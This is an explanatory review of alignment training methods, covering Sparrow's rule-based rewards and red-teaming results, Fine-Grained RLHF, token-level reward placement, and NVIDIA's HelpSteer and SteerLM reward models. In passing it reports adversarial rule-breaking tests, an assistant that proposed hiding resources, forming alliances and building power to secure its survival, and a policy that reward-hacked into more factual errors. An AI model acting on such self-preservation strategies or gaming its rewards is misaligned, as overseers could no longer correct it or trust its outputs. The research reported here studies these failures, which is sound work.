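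### What the training achieved

When raters tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. This figure covers 18 of the rules. DeepMind says its original dialogue model, which had instructions in its prompt but none of this training, broke the rules roughly three times as often. Raters also preferred Sparrow's answers to the baselines' answers. When they asked it a factual question, it gave a plausible answer with supporting evidence 78% of the time.

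The comparison with the baseline is more informative than the 8% itself. Raters were trying to cause violations, so the rate in ordinary conversation could be much lower, while more skilled or patient attackers might succeed more often. Sparrow could also break one rule far more often than the average suggests. If raters attacked 18 rules equally often and Sparrow broke 17 of them 5% of the time, it could break the last one 59% of the time and the average would still be 8%. Sparrow did not improve on every rule.

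The best evidence for separate rule labels is that when Glaese and colleagues trained a model on the preference reward alone, it broke the rules more often than a model trained on both rewards. A likely reason is that several rules forbid things that users want. Someone who describes a worrying rash may prefer a confident diagnosis to a suggestion to see a doctor, and training only on such choices would do little to discourage the diagnosis. In DeepMind's example of a refusal, a user asks how to hotwire a car, and Sparrow declines because the advice could lead to breaking the law. A rater looking only for the most useful answer might well have chosen the instructions.

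But rule labels can't replace preferences, because a chatbot can avoid most harms by saying very little. Kundu and colleagues saw something like this when they trained an assistant on judgments about what was best for humanity and gave it no reward for helpfulness. It did reasonably well for about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, then became evasive. A second assistant, whose reward model had also learned from human comparisons of helpfulness, did not become evasive. Sparrow's preference score serves the same purpose as those comparisons.

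Although Sparrow learned to follow its rules, it did worse than the baseline on tests of social bias. Both results are possible because raters label rule violations in one conversation at a time, while some biases appear only across many. Suppose a chatbot assumes that a nurse is a woman whenever the user doesn't specify the nurse's sex. A rater who sees one such answer may find nothing wrong with it, since many nurses are women. The pattern becomes visible only when someone compares hundreds of answers about nurses, engineers and other workers. Raters who see a single dialogue will often miss it, even if they are asked a clear question about stereotypes.

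### Harms that no rule covers

A list of rules also misses whatever its writers didn't foresee. DeepMind could estimate how often this happened because some raters had probed Sparrow with only the general harm rule. They produced 540 or 566 dialogues (the paper gives both numbers), and at least 19 of these, or about 3.5%, contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered. That percentage is out of all the dialogues, including any without harm, so the share among harmful dialogues could be higher.

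If the reward had used only the specific rules, those 19 dialogues could have received high rule scores. Reinforcement learning would then not have discouraged the behaviour, unless raters happened to mark it down in the preference task. Collecting more labels for the existing rules wouldn't help, because none of them covers this behaviour.

Developers therefore still need a general question, mainly to find gaps in the list of rules. Raters often disagree on "Was this harmful?", which makes their answers a poor training signal, but the disagreement matters less when the purpose is to find conversations worth reading. If one rater in three flags a conversation, a researcher can read it and decide whether the list needs another rule.

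A list of principles can leave gaps, as an example from Anthropic shows. Kundu and colleagues tested an assistant that had learned harmlessness from Anthropic's earlier constitution, a list of principles that didn't specifically target a desire for power. They asked what it would do if others might take away something essential for its survival. Its suggestions included hiding the thing, making alliances and building up its own power. Another assistant, trained on the general principle and on helpfulness, replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone to ensure its survival.

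A general question won't reveal every gap, because attackers who are free to choose their approach tend to try the same things. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from several projects into 20 topics. In an earlier Anthropic collection with open-ended instructions, more than a third of the conversations were about crime or requests for help with malicious acts. In their own collection, where the instructions named a rule and sometimes a demographic group, about 40% fell into two topics on racism and gender or race bias. The specific instructions focused attackers on the chosen area without making the conversations more alike. But the projects also differed in their models and participants, so this isn't a controlled test of the instructions.

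Neither collection of attacks closely resembled the problems people met in real use. Weidinger and colleagues included conversations that users of a Google system had flagged because the model did something undesirable. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, compared with around 1% of each collection of attacks. Many of the flagged answers may have been unhelpful rather than harmful, but a developer who relies only on paid attackers would rarely see such conversations. Developers can therefore also look for missing rules in users' complaints.

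If a reward model takes the rule as input, a developer who finds a gap can write a new rule and run the model again with it, but recent work suggests that this may not change its judgments. *SingGuard* (2026) presents a safety classifier that reads the current rules along with the content it judges, and warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee a different judgment. A classifier can learn to recognize content that usually counts as unsafe and make little use of the rule it is given.

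They address this by training the classifier on the same content under different rules. Some examples include the full list of rules, some a single rule that may be irrelevant, and some a rule with a new exemption or a wider scope. The correct label depends on the rule shown, so the same passage can be unsafe under one version and safe under another. Another language model also proposes new rules, and further models check that they are clear, general enough and applicable to the content. A developer who adds a rule to a system like Sparrow's would at least need to test the system on conversations that the new rule forbids and the old ones allow.

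## The case for marking each error where it occurs: Fine-Grained RLHF

Sparrow's raters judged whether a conversation broke a rule, but didn't mark the words that broke it. In Fine-Grained RLHF, Wu and colleagues had raters mark each error in the text, and gave the policy a reward for every sentence or part of a sentence.

The researchers also expected raters to find it easier to mark individual errors than to choose the better of two long answers. Such answers often have different faults, such as a false date in one and three lines of padding in the other. To choose between them, a rater must weigh the date against the padding rather than just notice each fault and mark it.

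The 2023 experiments used GPT-2 and T5, language models with fewer than a billion parameters that were already old by then. Their scores have little bearing on current assistants, although newer work has repeated parts of the comparison.

### Three kinds of error

The main experiment used ambiguous factual questions, such as when the Rams, an American football team, went to St Louis. The model received Wikipedia passages with each question and had to write an answer supported by them. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 1,000 human-written answers. They then sampled one answer from the fine-tuned model for each of about 2,850 further questions, and 15 selected crowdworkers marked the errors.

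| Error | Unit of the label | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The researchers settled for these coarser units because raters often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended. The agreement percentages aren't corrected for chance. Raters judged 75% of the answers incomplete, so two raters guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time, and 85% agreement works out to a kappa of 0.6.

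The error categories are not fully independent. Raters didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so a claim that was both false and irrelevant counted only as irrelevant. They also had a human-written answer to refer to, and counted background information as relevant only if that answer used it. Wu and colleagues inspected 20 mistakes made by their relevance reward model, and all of them concerned background information.

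Workers took about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer and correct it. The same workers also took about six minutes to read four answers to a question and give an overall preference, or a tie, for each of the six pairs.

### The reward for each token

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each kind of error. The relevance and factuality models give a segment +1 if they predict no error and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score. At token t, the policy's reward is

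r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [t ends segment j] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

The index k runs over the three reward models, and j over the segments that model k scores. The square bracket equals 1 if token t is the last one in the segment and 0 otherwise, so each score is applied as soon as its segment is complete. R_k is the score and w_k its weight, which was 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness in the main experiment. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied at every token, where a_t is the token and s_t is the question plus the answer so far.

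Suppose the policy answers the wool question with "Blot the wine with cold water, which is also good for rinsing lettuce. Then dab on some chlorine bleach." The first sentence has two parts and the second has one. If the reward models spot both problems and the completeness score is −0.4, the rewards before the KL penalty are:

| Reward arrives after | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
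|---|---|---|---|---|
| "water," | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| "lettuce." | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| "bleach." | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.32 |

Every other token gets zero. If the algorithm received only the sum at the end, the reward would be +0.18, with no sign that the bleach was the problem.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also credits each reward to the tokens before it, giving less weight to tokens further back. The negative reward after "bleach" therefore falls mainly on the second sentence, but some of it reaches the first.

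### The same toxicity score, paid sentence by sentence

In a simpler experiment, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming toxic. Toxicity was the only kind of error, and they measured it with Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence was added minus its score afterward.

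Suppose the toxicity is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.7 after two and 0.6 after three. The first version gives a reward of 0.4 at the end. The second gives −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1 after the three sentences, which adds up to −0.6 if an empty text scores zero. The intermediate scores always cancel, so the two totals differ by the same constant for every text. Both versions therefore rank any two continuations of a prompt in the same order, and differ only in where in the text they give reward.

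| | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the worst score among four samples for each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent text. Training with the sentence rewards gave better results on both measures, and toxicity also fell faster.

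The researchers tuned the two versions separately, using a KL weight of 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They had found that a lower KL weight reduces toxicity but raises perplexity, so the different weights may explain some of the drop in toxicity, though they can't explain why perplexity was also lower.

This is good evidence that placing a reward more precisely helps, at least for a small model writing up to 48 tokens. But Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so the experiment shows more efficient training towards a given score. No one checked whether readers found the text less offensive.

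### Better answers to questions, by a narrow margin

For the question-answering test, Wu and colleagues trained one policy on the three separate reward models and another on a reward model of overall preferences. Their raters found fewer errors of both marked kinds in the first policy's answers. The reward models' own predictions on the test questions show a similar pattern:

| Policy | Sentence parts with irrelevant text | Sentences with factual errors | Completeness score |
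|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 25.1% | −0.05 |
| Trained on overall preferences | 51.8% | 21.9% | 0.10 |
| Trained on marked errors | 48.7% | 18.4% | 0.14 |

These predictions favour the last policy because it was trained against the same reward models that produced them. They still show that training on overall preferences reduced factual errors but, oddly, made irrelevant text slightly more common. Training on the marked errors did not improve relevance overall either.

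Raters also compared 200 pairs of answers directly. On completeness, the policy trained on marked errors won 19.5% of the comparisons and lost 9.5%, with the rest tied. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

The overall preference result is much less certain. Raters preferred the policy trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the other policy in 24.5% (49 wins), and called the remaining 45% a tie. Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this wide almost 30% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point lead runs from about −4 to +16 points. So the experiment doesn't establish that raters preferred the answers from the policy trained on marked errors overall. But the other policy was trained on overall preferences, so even matching it here would be a respectable result for marked errors.

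The preference reward model may have been a weak baseline. It predicted the rater's choice in only 57.2% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of its pairs. Wu and colleagues take the difference as support for their view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a specific kind of error.

However, the two models were tested on different kinds of judgments. The preference model had to predict people's verdicts, and no model can predict the part of a verdict that depends on who the rater is. The completeness model had to predict rankings made by a formula, which are easier to learn because a formula applies the same standard every time. To produce them, the researchers matched each part of a rater's corrected answer to a sentence in the Wikipedia passages, did the same for four sampled answers, and ranked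 the samples by how well their passage sentences matched those of the corrected answer. The preference model had 14,981 training pairs and the completeness model 6,821, so the gap isn't due to a shortage of preference pairs. A fair test would ask people, for each pair of answers, which is more complete and which is better.

### Turning one weight up and down

With separate reward models, a developer can change the policy's behaviour by adjusting each model's weight, without collecting new labels. Wu and colleagues varied the relevance weight and kept the others fixed.

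| Relevance weight | Relevant sentence parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Giving relevance less weight makes answers more factual. Wu and colleagues explain that a high relevance weight pushes the policy to answer directly instead of drawing on the passages, and its made-up claims tend to appear in those direct answers.

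The reward formula also suggests why the length changes so much. A sentence copied correctly from a passage, with one comma and nothing relevant in it, gets 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight twice, once for each part. Adding this sentence lowers the total reward by 0.3 at a weight of 0.4 and by 0.1 at a weight of 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 at a weight of 0.2. A small change to a weight can have a large effect when it turns a loss into a gain, and the developer may not be able to predict this from the weights alone. Developers of any system with several scores have to decide how to choose the weights.

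Removing a reward model altogether shows which problems it had been preventing. These results are for the development questions, so they differ slightly from the ones above.

| Reward model removed | Relevant sentence parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
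| Completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

One question was about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. According to the passages, the disaster cost about $2 billion in total, including compensation and scrapping. When trained without the relevance model, the policy copied much of the salvage story and gave the total cost twice. Without the factuality model, it replied in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, which is wrong. Without the completeness model, it gave the right total but left out the disaster itself.

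Without the factuality model, 64.0% of sentences passed the factual check, down from 73.5% before any reinforcement learning. Training on the two remaining rewards had made the policy less truthful. This kind of reward hacking is a risk of basing rewards on a list of errors, because the policy can reduce every listed error while making more errors of a kind not on the list.

### Did the separate labels help, or the placement?

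Fine-Grained RLHF combined two changes. It had raters report separate kinds of error, and it applied the reward where each error occurred. *CoCA* (2026), which trains models on rubrics, treats these as separate decisions about how much credit each criterion earns and which tokens receive it.

The toxicity experiment changed only where the reward was placed. The question-answering experiment changed both the placement and the labels, so its gains can't be credited to the separate labels alone. Fine-Grained RLHF doesn't test a policy trained on the sum of the same three scores, given at the last token. That test would have shown whether the gains came from the separate labels (if the policy matched the fine-grained version) or from placement (if it did no better than the preference version).

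Two later projects come closer to separating the changes. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *2D-DPO*, had GPT-4o score every sentence of an answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. A weighted sum turns the five scores into one number r for each sentence. The method then pairs the best sentences of the chosen answer with the worst sentences of the rejected one, and trains the policy directly with a version of the DPO loss:

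loss = −Σ_k log σ( β · r(chosen, k) · D(chosen, k) − β · r(rejected, k) · D(rejected, k) )

D is the sum, over the tokens in a sentence, of log(π/π_ref), which measures how much more likely training has made that sentence. r controls how strongly each sentence affects training. Ordinary DPO has no r and uses a single D for the whole answer.

Li and colleagues also trained a version that used only the helpfulness scores, so the two versions differ only in the other four aspects. On Arena Hard, the Qwen2-7B model scored 29.4 with ordinary DPO, 29.8 with sentence scores for helpfulness and 30.3 with all five aspects. For Llama-3-8B, the scores were 25.9, 26.7 and 27.0. The order is the same on both models, but each score has a 95% margin of about two points, so neither increase is clearly more than noise.

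The method helped more on a Llama model that had not yet had any preference training, where it scored 6.9 against 3.7 for DPO. Li and colleagues don't report the helpfulness-only version for that model, so the comparison again can't separate the effect of where scores are placed from the effect of scoring aspects separately. The scores used for training came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones being trained, so some of the gain could be due to the quality of its judgments rather than the format of the scores.

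Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, keep several separate rewards and change only which parts of the answer each one applies to. The baseline method, GDPO, spreads each reward evenly over the whole answer. Their tasks include writing database queries, where programs check whether the query has the right format, runs, and returns the right result.

To find the tokens that matter for one reward, Zhai and colleagues run the policy over its own answer twice, once with and once without the information behind that check, such as the error message from a failed query. Tokens whose predictions change a lot get a high relevance score q. The token's share of the reward is then multiplied by

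weight = (1 − s) + s · q / (average q in the answer)

where s sets how far the reward follows relevance. If s is 0.5, a token with three times the average relevance gets double weight, and one with no relevance gets half. The weights average 1, so the total stays the same, much as in the toxicity experiment. When a query names a table that doesn't exist, most of the penalty lands on the table's name.

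Average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.6 points over GDPO on database queries and instruction following, with two models for each task. The clearest gain was for a 7-billion-parameter model writing queries, which improved from 71.6% to 73.2% with little variation between runs. In the other three cases, GDPO's scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain, or more. Precise placement seems to help modern models too, but much less than it helped GPT-2. These rewards also came from programs, which score the same answer the same way every time.

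### How precisely to mark an error

Human labels are noisy, and precise marks are the hardest to reproduce. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked raters to highlight what they liked and disliked in answers from Llama-3.1-8B and tick reasons for each mark. Agreement on the exact text and reasons was negligible, while agreement on which answer was better reached a kappa of 0.47. The researchers argue that raters who left a passage unmarked may not have disagreed with those who marked it, since they didn't have to mark everything. That argument is reasonable when the marks are used to find things to improve, but optional marking is a problem for a reward model like Wu and colleagues', which learns that unmarked text has no error.

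CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the marks as instructions for rewriting. Llama revised one disliked passage at a time, and each revision became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it. In human judgments on 40 new prompts, the resulting model had an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on raters' overall preferences. The 169-point difference corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, though its 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Raters took 455 seconds to mark a pair of answers and choose between them, only 9% longer than to choose alone. However, the higher-rated model was trained on rewritten text that the other never saw. Showing that the marks caused the improvement would require a third model, trained on rewrites that Llama made without them.

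Unreliable labels may also limit how finely a reward should be divided. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that when the preference signal is noisy and covers the whole answer, splitting it too finely can amplify the noise and destabilize training. They favour the sentence as the main unit because it usually makes a claim that someone can judge, while a single token often means little by itself. Wu and colleagues had chosen similar units because their raters couldn't agree on anything smaller.

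Chen and colleagues also don't use marked errors. They replace each sentence with alternative wordings, observe how the score from an ordinary preference reward model changes, and use the changes to divide that score among the sentences. They then make a limited adjustment within each sentence. They report more stable training, with answers about as good as those from competing methods. *Grad2Reward* (2026) calculates how much each token contributed to an AI judge's single verdict. For rubrics, *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains an additional model to find the tokens relevant to each criterion, and *DRACO* (2026) assigns passed and failed criteria to individual steps in an AI agent's work.

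If these methods work well enough, a developer can place rewards precisely without paying anyone to mark errors, and placement is no longer a reason to prefer one label format over another. But the methods only locate what influenced the reward model or judge. If a judge favors an answer because it recommends bleach, they will reward the sentence about bleach, which a rater who knows about wool would have marked as false.

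## The case for rating every answer on fixed attributes: HelpSteer

Wu and colleagues chose their three kinds of error for one task, answering factual questions from Wikipedia passages. A general assistant also has to summarise reports, write stories and explain gravity to children, so the same list may not suit its other tasks. The chip company NVIDIA instead picked a few qualities that raters could score in any answer.

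Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained only on which answers people prefer can learn to reward length. To avoid this, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) proposed scoring length separately from usefulness, so that a model could learn from examples that a short answer can be more useful than a long one.

### Five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4

| Attribute | What the rater judges | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
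|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the point entirely | Does just what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Accuracy and completeness | All wrong, or the task not attempted | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and consistency | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear throughout |
| Complexity | How much education the language requires | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it |
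| Verbosity | Length, given what the prompt calls for | As short as possible | Long, wordy or very detailed |

Neither end of the last two scales is better in itself. A physicist and a ten-year-old need different levels of complexity, and a developer can decide later which level to aim for. Helpfulness, however, is an overall rating, so raters still have to weigh everything up once, as well as giving the other four scores.

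The annotation guidelines include scored examples. In one, the user asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, give these scores for two correct replies:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

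The second reply is eight words long, but it gets a 2 for verbosity because the user asked for one word. It also loses a point for helpfulness.

The short answer about the wool jumper is harder to score. Three of its four sentences are right and the last recommends bleach. A correctness score of 3 requires that nothing be misleading and a score of 1 means mostly wrong, so the answer gets 2. It is clear (coherence 4), uses simple words (complexity 1) and is fairly short (verbosity 1). A helpfulness score of 2 fits an answer that is partly useful but misses the user's goal, though a rater who pictures the ruined jumper might well choose 1. The correctness scale measures how much of an answer is wrong, so raters have to reflect the seriousness of the mistake mostly in the helpfulness score.

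The verbosity scale also doesn't distinguish repetition from rich, insightful detail. The guidelines instruct raters to give a 4 to any very long answer, whatever makes it long, so a developer who penalises verbosity penalises both.

### SteerLM: training an assistant to answer at a requested level

NVIDIA designed the ratings for a training method called SteerLM. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, offered it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning that would also let users adjust an assistant's behaviour. It has four steps:

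1. Train a model to predict the attribute scores of an answer from human ratings.
2. Use this model to score every answer in a larger collection of conversations, including ones that nobody has rated.
3. Fine-tune a language model on these conversations, with the scores inserted next to the prompt.
4. Request high scores from the fine-tuned model, score the answers it produces, and fine-tune again on those answers with their predicted scores.

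The third step uses the ordinary loss for imitating text, with the scores a as an extra input:

loss = −Σ_t log P( y_t | x, a, y_1 … y_(t−1) )

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the answer's token at position t. The bleach answer would appear in training with the label "correctness 2", and the model would learn to produce half-correct answers like it when the label is 2. When the assistant is in use, the developer sets the label to correctness 4. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate the bleach answer as if it were a good one, unless the developer removed it from the training data.

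The first version scored answers from 0 to 9 on seven attributes, such as humour and toxicity, taken from Open Assistant, a dataset that volunteers wrote and rated. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 prompts. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant without labels got 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's total score, and adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. After a further round of training on the best answers, replacing the human labels with predicted ones raised the score from 98.1% to 102.7%. Dong and colleagues think the predictions helped by smoothing out differences between strict and lenient raters. The fourth step added only 0.5 points, and NVIDIA dropped it in its next project.

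Users could also turn the attributes up and down. Asked for a good way to spend a day, the model with humour set to 9 answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" Users could ask for toxic replies too, which could suit a villain in a video game but are an obvious risk elsewhere. Dong and colleagues suggest letting users control only some attributes unless they can justify controlling more.

### What the first HelpSteer achieved

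For HelpSteer, about 200 contractors in the United States rated 37,120 answers to roughly 10,000 prompts, scoring each answer independently of the others. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of answers, whereas the number of possible pairs to compare grows much faster.

NVIDIA trained Meta's Llama 2 70B with SteerLM on the Open Assistant conversations, using labels predicted from both datasets. The resulting model scored 7.54 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 marks out of 10. The same model fine-tuned without labels scored 6.29, and one trained with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's comparisons scored 7.21 and used nearly five times as much computing power.

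Some of this lead may come from length, which the attributes were supposed to control. Wang and colleagues requested a verbosity of 4, and the answers averaged 1,193 characters, compared with 832 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's Llama 2 chat model averaged 1,351 characters and scored only 6.86. Volunteers who didn't know which model was which also preferred the SteerLM answers, in 57.5% of comparisons with Meta's model and 62.9% of comparisons with the model trained by reinforcement learning.

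Leaving out any one attribute lowered the MT Bench score. Without correctness it fell to 6.92, almost as low as without all five (6.90). But the labels seem to affect more than the qualities they name. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true statements over common misconceptions, removing the correctness labels would be expected to lower the score most. It fell from 0.561 to 0.547 without them, and to 0.522 without the verbosity labels.

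Control over style was uneven. Turning up verbosity raised the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

### HelpSteer2: fewer answers, more raters

The second dataset is smaller, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and the team removed prompts that needed coding skills or a language other than English. The answers came mainly from three generations of NVIDIA's models, with some from the open model Mixtral and about 6% from people.

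At least three annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three gave helpfulness scores more than 2 points apart. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped prompts where large disagreements remained, much as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. This filtering and other quality checks removed about half of the annotations.

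Annotators now rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues found that this made the scores better calibrated, since a rater who thinks one answer is much better will leave a gap between the two scores. So even these absolute ratings involve some comparison.

NVIDIA used the ratings to train a regression reward model with five outputs, one for each attribute. To rank answers, a developer takes a weighted sum of the outputs. NVIDIA gave verbosity a negative weight in its sum.

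NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that such models separate helpfulness from length better than models trained on pairs. The reasoning is plausible, but a separate verbosity output doesn't guarantee this separation, because the error on the helpfulness output depends only on the helpfulness ratings. If raters give long answers higher helpfulness scores, the helpfulness output will learn to favour length. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with verbosity scores, so much of the separation probably came from the raters.

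### Why ratings can be compared across prompts

Adding the same amount to every score for one prompt doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's predictions, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose such a model gives the bleach answer a 4 and the long wool answer a 5, and gives the reply "No" to the question about the song a 2. Subtracting 6 from both wool scores would put them below the score for "No" without changing the predicted preferences or the loss. The bleach answer's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better than "No".

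A regression reward model doesn't have this freedom, because its loss compares every prediction with the raters' score on the same scale from 0 to 4. If raters gave the bleach answer 2 for helpfulness and the model predicts 4, the squared error is 4, no matter what the model predicts for any other answer.

SteerLM needs each label to mean the same thing for every prompt. With Bradley-Terry scores, an arbitrary bonus on laundry questions could put the bleach answer in the same group as excellent answers about other subjects, and the assistant would learn to produce both kinds when asked for a 4. Such a bonus matters less when a training method only compares answers to the same prompt, because it cancels out.

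Raters using the same scale may still apply different standards. Different people rated different prompts, and they may have been more generous with hard questions than with easy ones. Averaging three ratings reduces the effect of one strict rater, but not the effect of a habit most raters share.

### SteerLM 2.0: checking that the answer fits the request

The original SteerLM puts the requested scores in front of the model, but nothing in its loss checks whether a newly written answer deserves them. SteerLM 2.0 uses the reward model for this. With a for the requested scores, Bayes' rule gives the ideal probability of each answer:

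P(y | a, x) = P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(a | x)

P(y | x) is how likely an ordinary fine-tuned model is to write the answer, and P(a | x, y) is how likely the answer is to earn the requested scores. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the ordinary model can give only two answers to the wool question, one with bleach, which it writes 75% of the time, and one without, which it writes 25% of the time. The developer requests a correctness of 4. According to the reward model, the answer with bleach has a 2% chance of earning that score and the answer without it has a 60% chance. Multiplying each answer's two probabilities gives 0.015 and 0.15, so the ideal assistant would give the answer without bleach 91% of the time. The ordinary model's probabilities still affect the result, which discourages strange answers that happen to score well.

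The reward model outputs a single number for each attribute. To turn that number into a probability for each of the five levels, Wang and colleagues divide it by 4 to get a value r between 0 and 1, then use a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve on that range, with parameters 24r and 24 − 24r. For a predicted score of 3, r is 0.75 and the parameters are 18 and 6. If the five levels split the range equally, the chance of a 3 is about 64% and of a 4 about 30%.

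A real model can write far too many answers to calculate the ideal probabilities directly. NVIDIA therefore sampled ten answers per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and gave each one two weights:

w_i = P(a | x, y_i) · P(y_i | x) / Q′(y_i | a, x)

b_i = Q(y_i | a, x) / Q′(y_i | a, x)

Q is the assistant in training, which starts as a copy of Q′. Dividing by Q′ corrects for some answers being more likely to be in the sample. Training scales each set of weights to add up to 1, then changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to w_i − b_i. Every b_i is 0.1 at the start, so an answer with a w_i of 0.3 becomes more likely and one with 0.02 becomes less likely, until the two sets of weights match.

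The team requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but 2 for complexity and verbosity, because the new dataset's answers were about three times as long and asking for 4 gave worse results. The team could make that change without collecting new labels. But it trained SteerLM 2.0 with this one set of requests, so the experiments don't show whether users could still adjust the result.

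### A leading reward model, and assistants with mixed scores

In June 2024 a 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 took first place on RewardBench with 92.0%. RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, in 2,985 cases covering chat, safety and reasoning. NVIDIA had searched for the weights for combining attribute scores that worked best on RewardBench itself, so the result somewhat overstates the model's accuracy.

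Llama 3 70B reached 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2, 79.1% on Open Assistant, 73.9% on Anthropic's comparisons and only 66.1% on the first HelpSteer. Both HelpSteer datasets use the same five attributes and the same scale, so the gap of nearly 23 points between them can't come from the format. The second dataset had more raters per answer, much stronger filtering, and better and more varied answers.

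NVIDIA then used the Llama reward model and the ratings to train assistants in several ways, all with Llama 3 70B and the same collection of 100,000 example conversations:

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the conversations only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO on HelpSteer2 pairs | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| The same, plus DPO on newly sampled answers | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
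| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.618 | 34.4 | 41.1 |

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 mostly simple prompts and corrects scores for length. No assistant matched Meta's on all four tests, though Meta had used about 10 million training examples. SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT Bench but scored below plain fine-tuning on the other three. The team had used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep. The small differences on Arena Hard are within its margin of error of roughly 2 points.

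The best results on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard came from DPO. Its first round turned the ratings into ordinary preference pairs, treating the answer with the higher helpfulness score as the better one and ignoring the other four attributes. This somewhat weakens the argument that an assistant needs all five, although these raters' helpfulness scores were already close to their correctness scores.

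SteerLM's labels helped most when the example conversations varied in quality, because marking bad examples helps less when there are few of them. The labels raised the MT Bench score from 7.96 to 8.17 on the 100,000 conversations, which strong models had mostly written. On Open Assistant, where quality varied more, they raised it from 6.75 to 7.44 and raised the Arena Hard score from 9.8 to 19.2.

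### Where the scores stand now

First place on RewardBench no longer means much. By May 2025 the top reward models had passed 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues called the benchmark "no longer relevant" for the best of them. A model could also solve some of the maths items from formatting alone, because the correct answers presented their results differently from the wrong ones.

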